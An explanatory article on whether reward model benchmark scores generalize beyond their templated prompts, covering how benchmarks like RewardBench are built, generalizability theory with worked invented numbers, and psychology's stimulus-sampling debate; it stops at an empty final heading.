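# Do reward model results generalize beyond the templated prompts used to test them?

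## What reward model benchmarks measure and where their prompts come from

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, with higher numbers for better answers. "Better" may mean closer to what people prefer or, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes for mathematics and programming, correct. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons between answers. They use its scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train another language model, the policy model, to produce answers that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the policy model unchanged, draw N answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

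A flawed reward model passes its flaws on to whatever it trains or selects, so researchers compare reward models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. Many of the prompts come from filled-in templates or older benchmarks. The procedure for building an item often determines which answer counts as better, without anyone judging the answers themselves. When someone cites a score as evidence that one reward model or alignment method beats another, it matters whether the results carry over to other wordings, subjects and judges of quality.

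### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label from an annotator (a person who marks which answer is better) or from an automatic source. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these choices to scores. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

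If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training lowers the penalty log(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), where *a* is the preferred answer's score and *b* is the other answer's score. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The size of the differences also varies between reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) scored sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average gap per occupation was 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, mostly because the two score on different scales.

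Benchmarks therefore use pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random scoring yields 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect the result. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48, a version with one wrong word scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. The correct sentence's 0.01-point lead over the short wrong version counts as a full success, and its lower score than the longer one counts as a full failure.

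Best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the preferred answer has to outscore all the rejected ones. With four answers, random scoring succeeds 25% of the time, since each answer is equally likely to score highest. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward model configurations and found a best pairwise accuracy of 69.97% and a best four-way accuracy of 49.27%.

### Three things called a template

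Researchers use "template" to mean the fixed wording around a dataset item, a pattern that generates prompts, or the instruction given to a language model that does the scoring.

In a templated prompt, such as the invented example "A customer writes: {MESSAGE}. Draft a polite reply.", only the message changes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used templates like this to turn datasets on ethics and bias into preference items. For statements about justice, they always used "Is the following statement reasonable to say?" as the user's turn and had the reward model score the statement as the answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy model receives every creative-writing task under the same heading, with the same goal and list of requirements.

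Templated prompts are made by filling the blanks in a fixed text, such as "A {JOB} earns {N} dollars an hour and works {M} hours. What is the total pay?" Ten jobs, twenty wages and twenty values for hours yield 4,000 prompts, all with the same sentence structure and the same calculation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez adapted WinoGender, a similarly built dataset whose sentences combine an occupation with a male, female or neutral pronoun. Its 60 occupations gave them 240 pairs for each comparison of pronouns.

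A general language model needs an instruction to act as a reward model. For example, it might be told, "Read the question and both replies. Write A if the first is more useful, B if the second is." A language model that labels or scores answers in place of a person is called a judge. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses the same instruction across domains (subject areas such as mathematics or safety). The judge must compare two answers on whichever criteria fit the question, then give its choice in a set format.

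The choice of instruction can considerably change how accurately a language model judges answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the same language models as judges under two instructions, labeled ArenaHard and Alpaca. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in 68% of pairs under the first and 59% under the second, while GPT-4o-mini went from 63% to 56%. It seems most natural to treat the instruction as part of the reward model, so that a judge with a new instruction counts as a new reward model and needs its own test. The frame and the pattern are part of the test, so a reward model that does badly when they change is still the same reward model.

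### How an item gets its right answer

The easiest way to label which of two answers is better is to make one worse on purpose. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used reward model benchmark, paired working code with code that contained bugs. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a question and then insert factual errors into its own answer. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, they gave GPT-4o an over-cautious system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and used the resulting refusals as rejected answers. *SparseRM* (2025) asks a language model for both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question in a single request.

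When a task has a checkable result, a program can label answers by running unit tests on code or matching a final answer. Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from the same language model and applied each source benchmark's checks. They generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. Other benchmark builders use a judge to label answers. Frick and colleagues avoided judges and, for open-ended prompts, used 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

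They object to deliberately spoiled answers because forced errors look different from the errors a policy model makes in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Its factuality items include both kinds of rejected answer, and mistakes from ordinary sampling were harder for reward models to catch than mistakes made on request. A high score on planted errors may then overstate how well a reward model handles natural ones.

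Benchmark labels can also be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' choices on 20,986 items and looked for items where stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official label. They flagged 5% of the items that passed their filters. The flag rate was 1% to 3% for RM-Bench's mathematics items, which are labeled using a program that matches final answers, and 10% to 12% for its code items, which are labeled using unit tests. It was 13% for the original RewardBench's chat items, whose labels come from existing, manually filtered preference data.

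The worst group was RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, at 32%. These pair a short correct answer with a longer or better formatted one that contains a planted error. Human annotators checked that the error was present, but not that the short answer was better. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason for review, not as a correction. They estimate that 81% of flagged items were mislabeled or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest, though this estimate relies on GPT-5.4's assessment of other models' judgments.

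### How Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems in RewardBench 2. The benchmark is still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on it alongside four others. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, narrowed from a first set of roughly 3,000. For 1,313 of them, about 70%, the researchers started from unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots, collected with consent through the WildChat project. They used classifiers to sort the questions by quality and topic, inspected them by hand, and found no overlap with twenty common language model benchmarks.

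Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one preferred and three rejected answers.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Source of rejected answers | What settles the label | Share flagged by Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Unseen, from users | Ordinary answers, and answers under a system prompt asking for subtle errors | Agreement of two judges | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Unseen, from users, plus an added constraint | Ordinary answers that break the constraint | Checking program | 21% |
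| Math | 183 | Unseen, from users | Ordinary wrong answers | Majority vote of sampled answers, then a manual check | 9% |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | Ordinary answers, and answers under altered system prompts | Judge with written rubrics, and human checks | 7% |
| Focus | 495 | Unseen, from users | Answers to a slightly different question | Construction | 10% |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the researchers with AI help | Altered system prompts | Manual check | Not audited |

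In the factuality domain, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, around 30%. For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the user's question, and answers to the rewritten question became the rejected ones. For example, one user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected answer covers the environmental damage instead. The researchers verified this method but did not check every item it produced. Ties contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

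"Unseen" and "human" describe the raw prompt, but the finished item can be more artificial. In the instruction-following domain, Malik and colleagues added a constraint from a fixed list, such as a ban on the letter *u*, to each user question. This is a template in the first sense, with a real question in the slot. This domain also has the highest flagged share, perhaps because an answer can satisfy the constraint and still be the worse reply. Malik and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that their general quality would be similar, and removed the constraints that most damaged the answers.

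The final score is an unweighted average over the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. This weighting is a judgment about what matters and doesn't follow from the data.

### Reused prompts

Malik and colleagues compare their benchmark with eight earlier benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. By their count, only one contains any unseen prompts, the Chatbot Arena portion of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Several benchmarks reuse the same prompts. Lambert and colleagues took chat prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests for chatbots, and coding prompts from HumanEvalPack. RM-Bench uses much the same prompts, as do ReWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases, and the multilingual M-RewardBench. Zhou and Li also took the starting prompts for their 2026 benchmark from existing sets, such as Arena-Hard, MATH-500 and HumanEval, and had language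 models write tailored versions.

When benchmarks reuse existing prompts, test material can leak into training data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report that the developers of one Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Land and Bikel found that a later Skywork model, which scores near the top on RewardBench 2, matched the official label on 78% of the preference items they flagged, compared with 38% for its peers. Either leakage or tuning to the benchmark would explain this gap, and Land and Bikel could not tell which.

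Prompt reuse also makes agreement between benchmarks weaker evidence that results generalize. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench correlate at 0.98. RewardBench 2, which uses mostly new prompts, correlates with the original at 0.97, which is evidence that results can hold when the prompts change. But three of the 17 models scored very badly, some of them after training on deliberately reversed labels, and a few very low scores will raise almost any correlation. The two versions of RewardBench agreed less well on reward models from other developers.

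### The question

Claims based on these scores tend to extend beyond the tested prompts. Liu and colleagues call RM-Bench a reliable reference for choosing reward models for alignment. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of both RewardBench papers, said that users filtering data or choosing among answers can pick the best model for their domain and see correlated performance. The best-of-N experiments behind that remark covered seven existing tasks, which did not include domains such as drafting insurance letters, and used answers from a single policy model. By contrast, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) acknowledges that its main experiments used only one version of a multiple-choice format.

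An accuracy score is the share of a benchmark's items on which a reward model ranked the labeled answer first. A claim that the result generalizes is about the share it would get right over all the prompts, wordings and sources of labels that the claim covers. Ordinary error bars account for only part of that difference. A reward model that succeeds on half of the 160 instruction-following prompts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which covers only the variation expected from drawing more prompts from the same pool, built in the same way. It leaves out the effect of conditions that stayed the same throughout the test but could have been different. Statisticians call any such condition of measurement a facet. If reward model A outscores reward model B on a benchmark, the standard error therefore does not show how likely A is to stay ahead when someone else picks the prompts,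 writes the templates and decides which answers are better.

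## How generalizability theory divides the variation in a benchmark score

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much a score would change if someone repeated the measurement under different conditions. It comes from educational testing. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) credits the first full account to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Older test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error. Generalizability theory splits that error by source, so a tester can see which source is large and design the next test to reduce it.

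### What the score should generalize to

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) introduces the theory's terms with a hypothetical writing test, in which people write essays on set topics and raters mark them. The people are the objects of measurement, and topics and raters are the facets. The universe of generalization is the full set of topics and raters over which the scores should hold, and the tester decides what belongs in it. One tester may accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater. Another may want high school teachers, and so have little use for results from college instructors.

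On a reward model benchmark, the reward models are the objects of measurement, and templates, items, domains and annotators are facets. Two facets, template and item, are enough to show how the method works.

A design is crossed when every item appears in every template. This is easy to arrange when the template is a frame around a dataset item, since the tester can put the same customer message into ten differently worded templates. A design is nested when each template has its own items. Templates with blanks to fill usually lead to nested designs, because the wage and hours that complete a question about pay don't fit a question about train times. A nested design can't separate the effect of an item from the effect of that item in that particular template. Brennan therefore prefers a crossed design for the study that estimates the components, even if the later test will be nested.

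Facets are also either fixed or random. In Brennan's example, each person writes on three topics and two raters mark every essay. The same data give a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 if the topics are treated as random and 0.88 if they are treated as fixed. The higher figure supports a narrower claim, about how people would rank if new raters marked essays on the same three topics. If every facet is fixed, the error is zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical for a measurement procedure. This happens with a leaderboard score if the only claim is that the reward model got 74% of the listed items right. Treating templates as random avoids the problem but assumes that the tested templates resemble a random sample from the universe, an assumption psychologists have long disputed for their own experimental materials.

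### Seven components of one score

Let X be 1 if reward model p ranks the preferred answer to item i first when the item sits in template t, and 0 otherwise. (The letter p originally stood for "person".) The theory writes this score as

X = μ + p + t + i + pt + pi + ti + pti,e

where μ is the average over all reward models, templates and items, and each later term is a deviation from what the earlier terms predict. The theory treats the deviations as uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of a single score. The values below are invented and describe no real benchmark.

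| Component | Where the variation comes from | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| var(p) | Some reward models are more accurate than others over the whole universe | 0.0009 |
| var(t) | Some templates are harder for every reward model | 0.0025 |
| var(i) | Some items are harder for every reward model | 0.07 |
| var(pt) | A template helps some reward models and hurts others | 0.0016 |
| var(pi) | A reward model does unusually well or badly on an item, whatever the template | 0.03 |
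| var(ti) | A template makes particular items harder for every reward model | 0.005 |
| var(pti,e) | Peculiarities of one reward model on one item in one template, plus random noise | 0.10 |

The variance components sum to 0.21, which is the variance of a yes/no score when average accuracy is 70% (0.7 × 0.3). The component for reward models is 0.0009, and its square root is 0.03, so the models' accuracies over the universe typically lie about 3 percentage points from their average. A template also typically shifts a given reward model's accuracy by 4 points relative to the others.

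That 4-point shift, var(pt), is the main threat to a ranking obtained with a single template. A template that lowers reward model A's accuracy by 5 points and raises B's by 5 can reverse their order, whereas one that lowers every model's accuracy by 5 points doesn't change the ranking.

The last component mixes an interaction with noise. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a tester can separate the two only by repeating the same scoring several times. A reward model that outputs a number will normally give the same number again, so there is little noise to remove. A judge that writes out its reasoning may change its verdict between runs. Averaging over runs then helps, but Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) show in *Beyond the Singular* that extra generations per prompt reduce only the variation within prompts, not the variation between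 them.

### How mean squares give the components

Suppose a tester runs 20 reward models on 1,000 items in each of ten templates. Each reward model's accuracy is then an average over 10,000 scorings. The mean square for reward models, MS(p), is the variance of those 20 averages multiplied by 10,000. It would be above zero even if all 20 were equally good over the whole universe, because each would still have had luck with the particular templates and items. Brennan's formulas, rewritten for templates and items, give the expected values:

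expected MS(p) = var(pti,e) + n_t × var(pi) + n_i × var(pt) + n_t × n_i × var(p)

expected MS(pt) = var(pti,e) + n_i × var(pt)

expected MS(pi) = var(pti,e) + n_t × var(pi)

expected MS(pti) = var(pti,e)

Here n_t is the number of templates and n_i the number of items in each. With the invented components, the four mean squares should be about 11.0, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.1. To estimate var(p) from them, the tester subtracts 1.7 and 0.4 from 11.0 to remove the luck with templates and items. This subtracts the residual 0.1 twice, so the tester adds it back once. Dividing the resulting 9.0 by 10,000 gives var(p) = 0.0009. Similarly, var(pt) is (1.7 − 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.0016.

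Observed mean squares vary around their expected values, so the subtraction can give a negative estimate. If MS(pt) were 0.09 and MS(pti) were 0.10, the estimate of var(pt) would be −0.00001. Since a true variance cannot be negative, this result means that either the component or the study is too small for the data to distinguish the component from zero. Analysts usually replace the estimate with zero in later calculations. A strongly negative estimate is a reason to suspect that the statistical model does not fit.

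A variance component can be estimated as zero even when the true variance is not zero. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated weakly grouped yes/no scores and fitted a model with two variance components. Both estimates were exactly zero, even though the simulated data had groups.

### How well a test ranks reward models

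The generalizability coefficient compares the real differences between reward models with the error that affects their ranking:

coefficient = var(p) / [var(p) + var(pt)/n_t + var(pi)/n_i + var(pti,e)/(n_t × n_i)]

The formula omits var(t), var(i) and var(ti) because they shift the scores of all reward models equally. Each remaining error component shrinks as the tester averages over more conditions. A decision study puts planned numbers of templates and items into this formula. It requires no further testing once the components are known. The invented components give the following results.

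| Design | Scorings per reward model | Coefficient | Standard error of a difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| 1 template, 10,000 items | 10,000 | 0.36 | 5.7 |
| 10 templates, the same 1,000 items in each | 10,000 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 10 templates, a different 1,000 items in each | 10,000 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| 25 templates, the same 400 items in each | 10,000 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
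| 100 templates, the same 100 items in each | 10,000 | 0.73 | 2.6 |

For the design in the top row, the error is 0.0016 + 0.03/1,000 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.00173, so the coefficient is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00173) = 0.34. Nearly all the error is var(pt), which is divided by the number of templates, here one. Using ten times as many items, for 10,000 scorings, raises the coefficient by only 0.02. With one template and an unlimited number of items, it would approach var(p) / [var(p) + var(pt)], or 0.36. Spreading the same 10,000 scorings over ten templates raises it to 0.82. More templates are not always better, because with 100 templates, 10,000 scorings cover only 100 items, and the choice of items becomes the largest source of error.

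Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks that rely on a single judge. The variance from the interaction between the tested system and the judge replaces var(pt), and adding items does not reduce it.

According to Brennan, the coefficient roughly equals the expected correlation between two tests of the same design. If two laboratories each picked one template and 1,000 items of their own and scored the same reward models, their results would correlate at about 0.34. If the effects follow a normal distribution, such a test puts a randomly chosen pair of reward models in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the crossed design with ten templates and 50% for guessing.

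The standard error of the difference between two reward models' scores is the square root of twice the error variance of one score. With one template and 1,000 items, that is √(2 × 0.00173), or 5.9 points. An analyst who ignores the template leaves 0.0016 out of the error variance and gets √(2 × 0.00013), or 1.6 points. If model A leads model B by 5 points, the lead looks secure when the standard error is 1.6 points, but it is less than one standard error when that figure is 5.9. The smaller standard error is correct for claims about new items in the same template, and the larger one for claims about new items in a new template.

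The analyst cannot discover the larger figure from data with only one template. Such data cannot separate a reward model's general accuracy from how well that template happens to suit it, so the estimate of var(p) is actually var(p) + var(pt), or 0.0025. The usual calculation then gives a coefficient of 0.95, with no sign of a problem in the results.

### Absolute scores, and what else moves the coefficient

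Some decisions depend on the score itself, such as a rule that a reward model must reach 80% accuracy before anyone trains with it. An unusually easy template then matters even if it raises every model's score equally. Brennan's coefficient for this purpose, the index of dependability, adds var(t)/n_t + var(i)/n_i + var(ti)/(n_t × n_i) to the error. With the invented values, it is 0.17 for one template and 1,000 items and 0.63 for ten templates sharing 1,000 items, compared with 0.34 and 0.82 without the added terms.

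The larger error also applies to comparisons between papers. If one team scored A with its own template and 1,000 items, and another team scored B with a different template and different items, the difficulty of the templates and items no longer cancels, and the standard error of the difference rises from 5.9 to 9.3 points.

Both coefficients depend on which reward models are tested. If a tester adds a few very bad ones and var(p) rises to 0.01, the coefficient for one template and 1,000 items rises from 0.34 to 0.85. But the test is no better at separating two good reward models, because the standard error of a difference is still 5.9 points. Similarly, a few very low scores produce the 0.97 correlation between the two versions of RewardBench.

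The coefficient can also be high even if the labels are wrong. The Stanford chapter compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If a benchmark consistently labels the longer answer as better, reward models that favor length will do well on it under every template, and their advantage will count as a real difference in the coefficient.

### Estimating many templates from partial data

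Scoring every item with ten templates takes ten times as many scorings as using one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which lets a tester skip most of them. A full table of one language model's results would have a row for each template, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the answer is correct. The tester fills in a small share of the cells. At each step, the procedure picks a template with the fewest scorings so far, then pairs it with an item that has the fewest, which keeps the coverage even.

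A logistic regression then estimates how easy each template is (θ) and how difficult each item is (β), using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

The estimate for a template combines its observed results with predictions for the items it wasn't tested on. Suppose a template has 15 correct answers on 20 items, and the regression predicts an average accuracy of 68% on the other 980. The estimated accuracy is (15 + 0.68 × 980) / 1,000, or 68.1%. When there are too few results to estimate every template and item separately, the regression can use features such as a numerical summary of a template's text, so that results from one template contribute to the estimates for templates with similar wording.

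On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues accurately estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 templates with only as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs, or 2% of the number needed to run every template on every question. They suggest reporting the median for typical use, the 5th percentile for people who write poor prompts and the 95th for experts. The method needs only right-or-wrong results, so it should carry over to pairwise accuracy, although their main experiments tested language models answering questions.

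PromptEval's formula has no term for a template that makes some items harder and others easier, and the proof that its estimates converge on the truth assumes the formula is correct. PromptEval also covers only the templates the tester supplies. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which is for developers who search for a good template and then report the best one's score. That score tends to be too high, because the search favors templates that happened to do well on the test items.

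PromptEval also handles each language model separately, so estimating var(pt) requires a run for every reward model. Later work combines information across models. *N²* (2025) reuses the PromptEval data, with 15 models and 57 tasks, and estimates missing results from those of models and tasks that behave similarly. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues use tensor factorization, which describes a table with three or more dimensions through a small number of shared patterns.

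### Mixed-effects models for clustered items

Items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, translations of one question, or many prompts from one template. Items in a cluster share peculiarities, so 1,000 clustered items provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the correct standard error of a model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the standard error calculated without accounting for the clusters.

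A mixed-effects model takes the clusters into account directly. It has fixed effects, which it estimates one by one, and random effects, for which it estimates mainly a variance. Mandujano Reyes uses the form

score = μ + model + cluster + item within cluster + residual

with the tested models as fixed effects and clusters and items as random effects. The example has six language models, all with about 7 billion parameters and similar accuracy, on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The first attempt included a random effect for subject and none for the individual question. It gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question effect brought that down to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a plain question-by-question comparison. All six models answered the same questions, so a question's difficulty cancels when one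 model's score is subtracted from another's. Without the question effect, the fit counts that difficulty as noise.

If the clusters are templates, this form accounts for var(t) but leaves out var(pt). The omission matters because var(pt) can change a ranking, while var(t) cannot, since a template effect that all models share cancels when they are compared. To get the 5.9 points of the invented example instead of something near 1.6, the analyst has to add a random effect for each combination of reward model and template. Estimating it takes at least two templates, and preferably many more.

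Mixed-effects models also work with incomplete tables. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to safety tests in which language models run inside different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work. The analysis with mean squares could not include Gemini 3 Pro, which was missing one result, so it covered only five models. A second analysis used restricted maximum likelihood, a common way of fitting mixed-effects models, and kept all six.

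Bayesian versions add prior assumptions about how large the variances are likely to be, which makes the estimates more stable when data are scarce. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built such a framework at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *HiBayES*. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored clusters gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, accounted for them, but its estimates varied considerably with the amount and type of data.

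### Few conditions and yes/no scores

A variance is hard to estimate from a few cases. Even if a tester knew the exact accuracy of five reward models over the whole universe, the 95% interval for var(p) would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, assuming a normal distribution. Testing thousands of items does not help, because there are still too few reward models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the coefficient was also uncertain with small samples. With five or six models, and at most four scaffolds and four benchmarks, three versions of the analysis gave 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00. Their intervals all started at zero and ended between 0.75 and 0.89, so the data were compatible with anything from a worthless ranking to a good one.

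Anand prefers to report the smallest difference a test can detect, which is 1.96 times the standard error of a difference and does not involve the variance between systems. With 42 systems, the interval for this smallest detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. But the detectable difference depends on var(pt) or its equivalent for judges, so it would also be uncertain in a study with two or three templates.

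With yes/no scores, the percentage of variance attributed to reward models also depends on average accuracy. The total variance of a single score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. If the reward models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, differences between models account for 0.4% of the variance in the first case and 1.9% in the second. A reader comparing these percentages would think the easier benchmark separates reward models four times as well, even though the spread in points is identical.

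The spread in accuracy also narrows near the top of the scale. On the log-odds scale that PromptEval uses, an improvement of half a unit raises accuracy from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97%. A benchmark can therefore have a high coefficient overall and still fail to separate the strongest reward models, which get almost everything right. The Stanford chapter also estimates components on the log-odds scale, which makes easy and hard benchmarks easier to compare, though the results are no longer in points of accuracy.

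## Psychology's dispute over treating stimuli as a random sample

Stimuli are the words, pictures or stories that psychologists show people in an experiment. Psychologists usually want to draw conclusions about a whole category, such as nouns or angry faces, after showing only a few members of it. Since the 1960s they have argued over which statistics this generalization requires, and over whether hand-picked stimuli can count as a random sample at all. Reward model research that uses templates has the same problem. A few people write the templates, nobody has defined the population they come from, and the conclusions are usually about prompts in general.

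### Coleman and Clark's argument

Edmund Coleman, who studied the psychology of language, raised the problem in 1964. Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 and named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because researchers analyzed their words as a fixed effect but drew conclusions that required treating them as a random sample. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell Coleman's thought experiment. Two experimenters study how well people perform a task with words, such as typing them. The first believes people do better with nouns, the second with verbs. Both are wrong, because average performance is the same over all English nouns as over all English verbs. Yet each draws a few nouns and verbs at random, tests participants on them, and finds a statistically significant difference in the direction they predicted.

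Neither has miscalculated. The argument runs as follows:

1. The claim is about all nouns and all verbs.
2. Words of the same class differ, and some nouns are easier than others for nearly everyone.
3. Two short lists will therefore almost always differ somewhat in difficulty, even if the two classes don't.
4. The usual test averages each participant's results over the words, then compares the noun–verb difference with the variation between participants.
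5. More participants make that test more sensitive, but they do nothing to make the lists more typical.

A significant result therefore shows that other people would probably also do better on these nouns than on these verbs, but other nouns and verbs might give the opposite result.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical experiment, nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, and typing times within each class have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If the experimenter uses ten nouns and ten verbs, the choice of words alone typically makes the two lists' average times differ by about 22 milliseconds. If the participants' own noun–verb differences have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, 25 participants give a standard error of 12 milliseconds, and the usual test finds a nonexistent difference about 35% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 400 participants, the standard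 error falls to 3 milliseconds and the false positive rate rises to about 79%.

In a reward model test, the items correspond to the participants and the templates to the words. Both sides of the comparison usually use the same templates, unlike in the comparison of nouns with verbs, so only the interaction between templates and reward models can distort the result.

### Clark's test and its critics

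Clark proposed a test that allows for luck with words as well as luck with people. When there are two conditions, the researcher divides the observed difference by the standard error due to participants and squares the result, which gives F1. The same calculation with the standard error due to words gives F2. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

This is the same as 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2, so the formula in effect adds the two error variances. Suppose F1 is 6 and F2 is 5, and values above about 4 are significant. F1 and F2 are each significant, but min F′ is only 2.7, which is not. Leftover noise enters both F1 and F2, so the formula counts it twice, which makes min F′ a lower bound on the more exact statistic F′.

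In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson checked these tests on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 on their own gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which supports Clark. But when the words differed little from one another, or the treatment affected all participants about equally, min F′ and F′ were so conservative that they would miss many real effects.

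As a shortcut, many researchers accepted an effect if F1 and F2 were both significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, point out that Clark never recommended this and that it has no statistical justification. The example with F values of 6 and 5 meets this criterion but fails Clark's test. Baguley is more forgiving in *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, noting that the problem is subtle, that the solutions are far from basic, and that in some situations the problem doesn't arise.

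Raaijmakers and colleagues also argue that Clark's correction is often unnecessary. If the experimenter matches the words in the two conditions, or counterbalances them so that every word appears in each condition for some participants, then F1 is the correct test. Two reward models that score the same items in the same templates look like a perfectly counterbalanced experiment, so their argument is the best available defense of testing with a single template. But the defense holds only if templates and reward models don't interact, which nobody can check with one template.

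### Studies with one stimulus per category

Clark's successors mostly discussed how to analyze experiments with several stimuli. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, were more worried about experiments with one stimulus per category, such as a study of gender with one male and one female experimenter. They put the effective sample size of such a study at one, however many participants it has. If people are more courteous to the female experimenter, the data can't show whether the reason is her gender, her voice or her manner. Their objection therefore goes beyond generalization, because the study doesn't establish an effect of gender even for the place and time in which it was run.

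Research on child witnesses had this problem. Studies disagreed about whether jurors believe children less than adults, more, or equally. Most had shown jurors one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven mock jurors rate each. Credibility varied far more within the age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

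Using two stimuli per category helps less than one might expect. If children and adults are equally credible on average, two children will both outscore two adults, or both score below them, one time in three. When the categories do differ, a study with one stimulus from each can find a significant difference in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. In their example, where the two groups overlap by about half, the chance of drawing such a pair is 10.7%. Adding participants makes the error more likely, because the misleading difference is then more likely to reach significance.

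Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They emailed faculty and students a description of a study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions and the man got help more often. Half the descriptions referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and the other half called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Fewer than 15% of the faculty who read the general labels objected that the study needed more men and women, compared with 63% of those who read the names. Among undergraduates, the figures were zero and 8%.

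Benchmark results usually come with the general kind of label, such as "safety" or "ethics". Ghazaryan and Dönmez, for example, put every statement about justice after the same question. If a reward model did worse there than on another topic with another template, the template would explain the result as well as the topic would, though a reader would naturally blame the topic. Printing the template next to the score would make this easier to see, just as naming Frank and Judy does. A comparison between two reward models on the same template is less open to this criticism. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments in which the same stimulus appears in every condition from their main criticism, leaving only the question of whether the result would hold for other stimuli.

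### Crossed random factors and a brain-imaging test case

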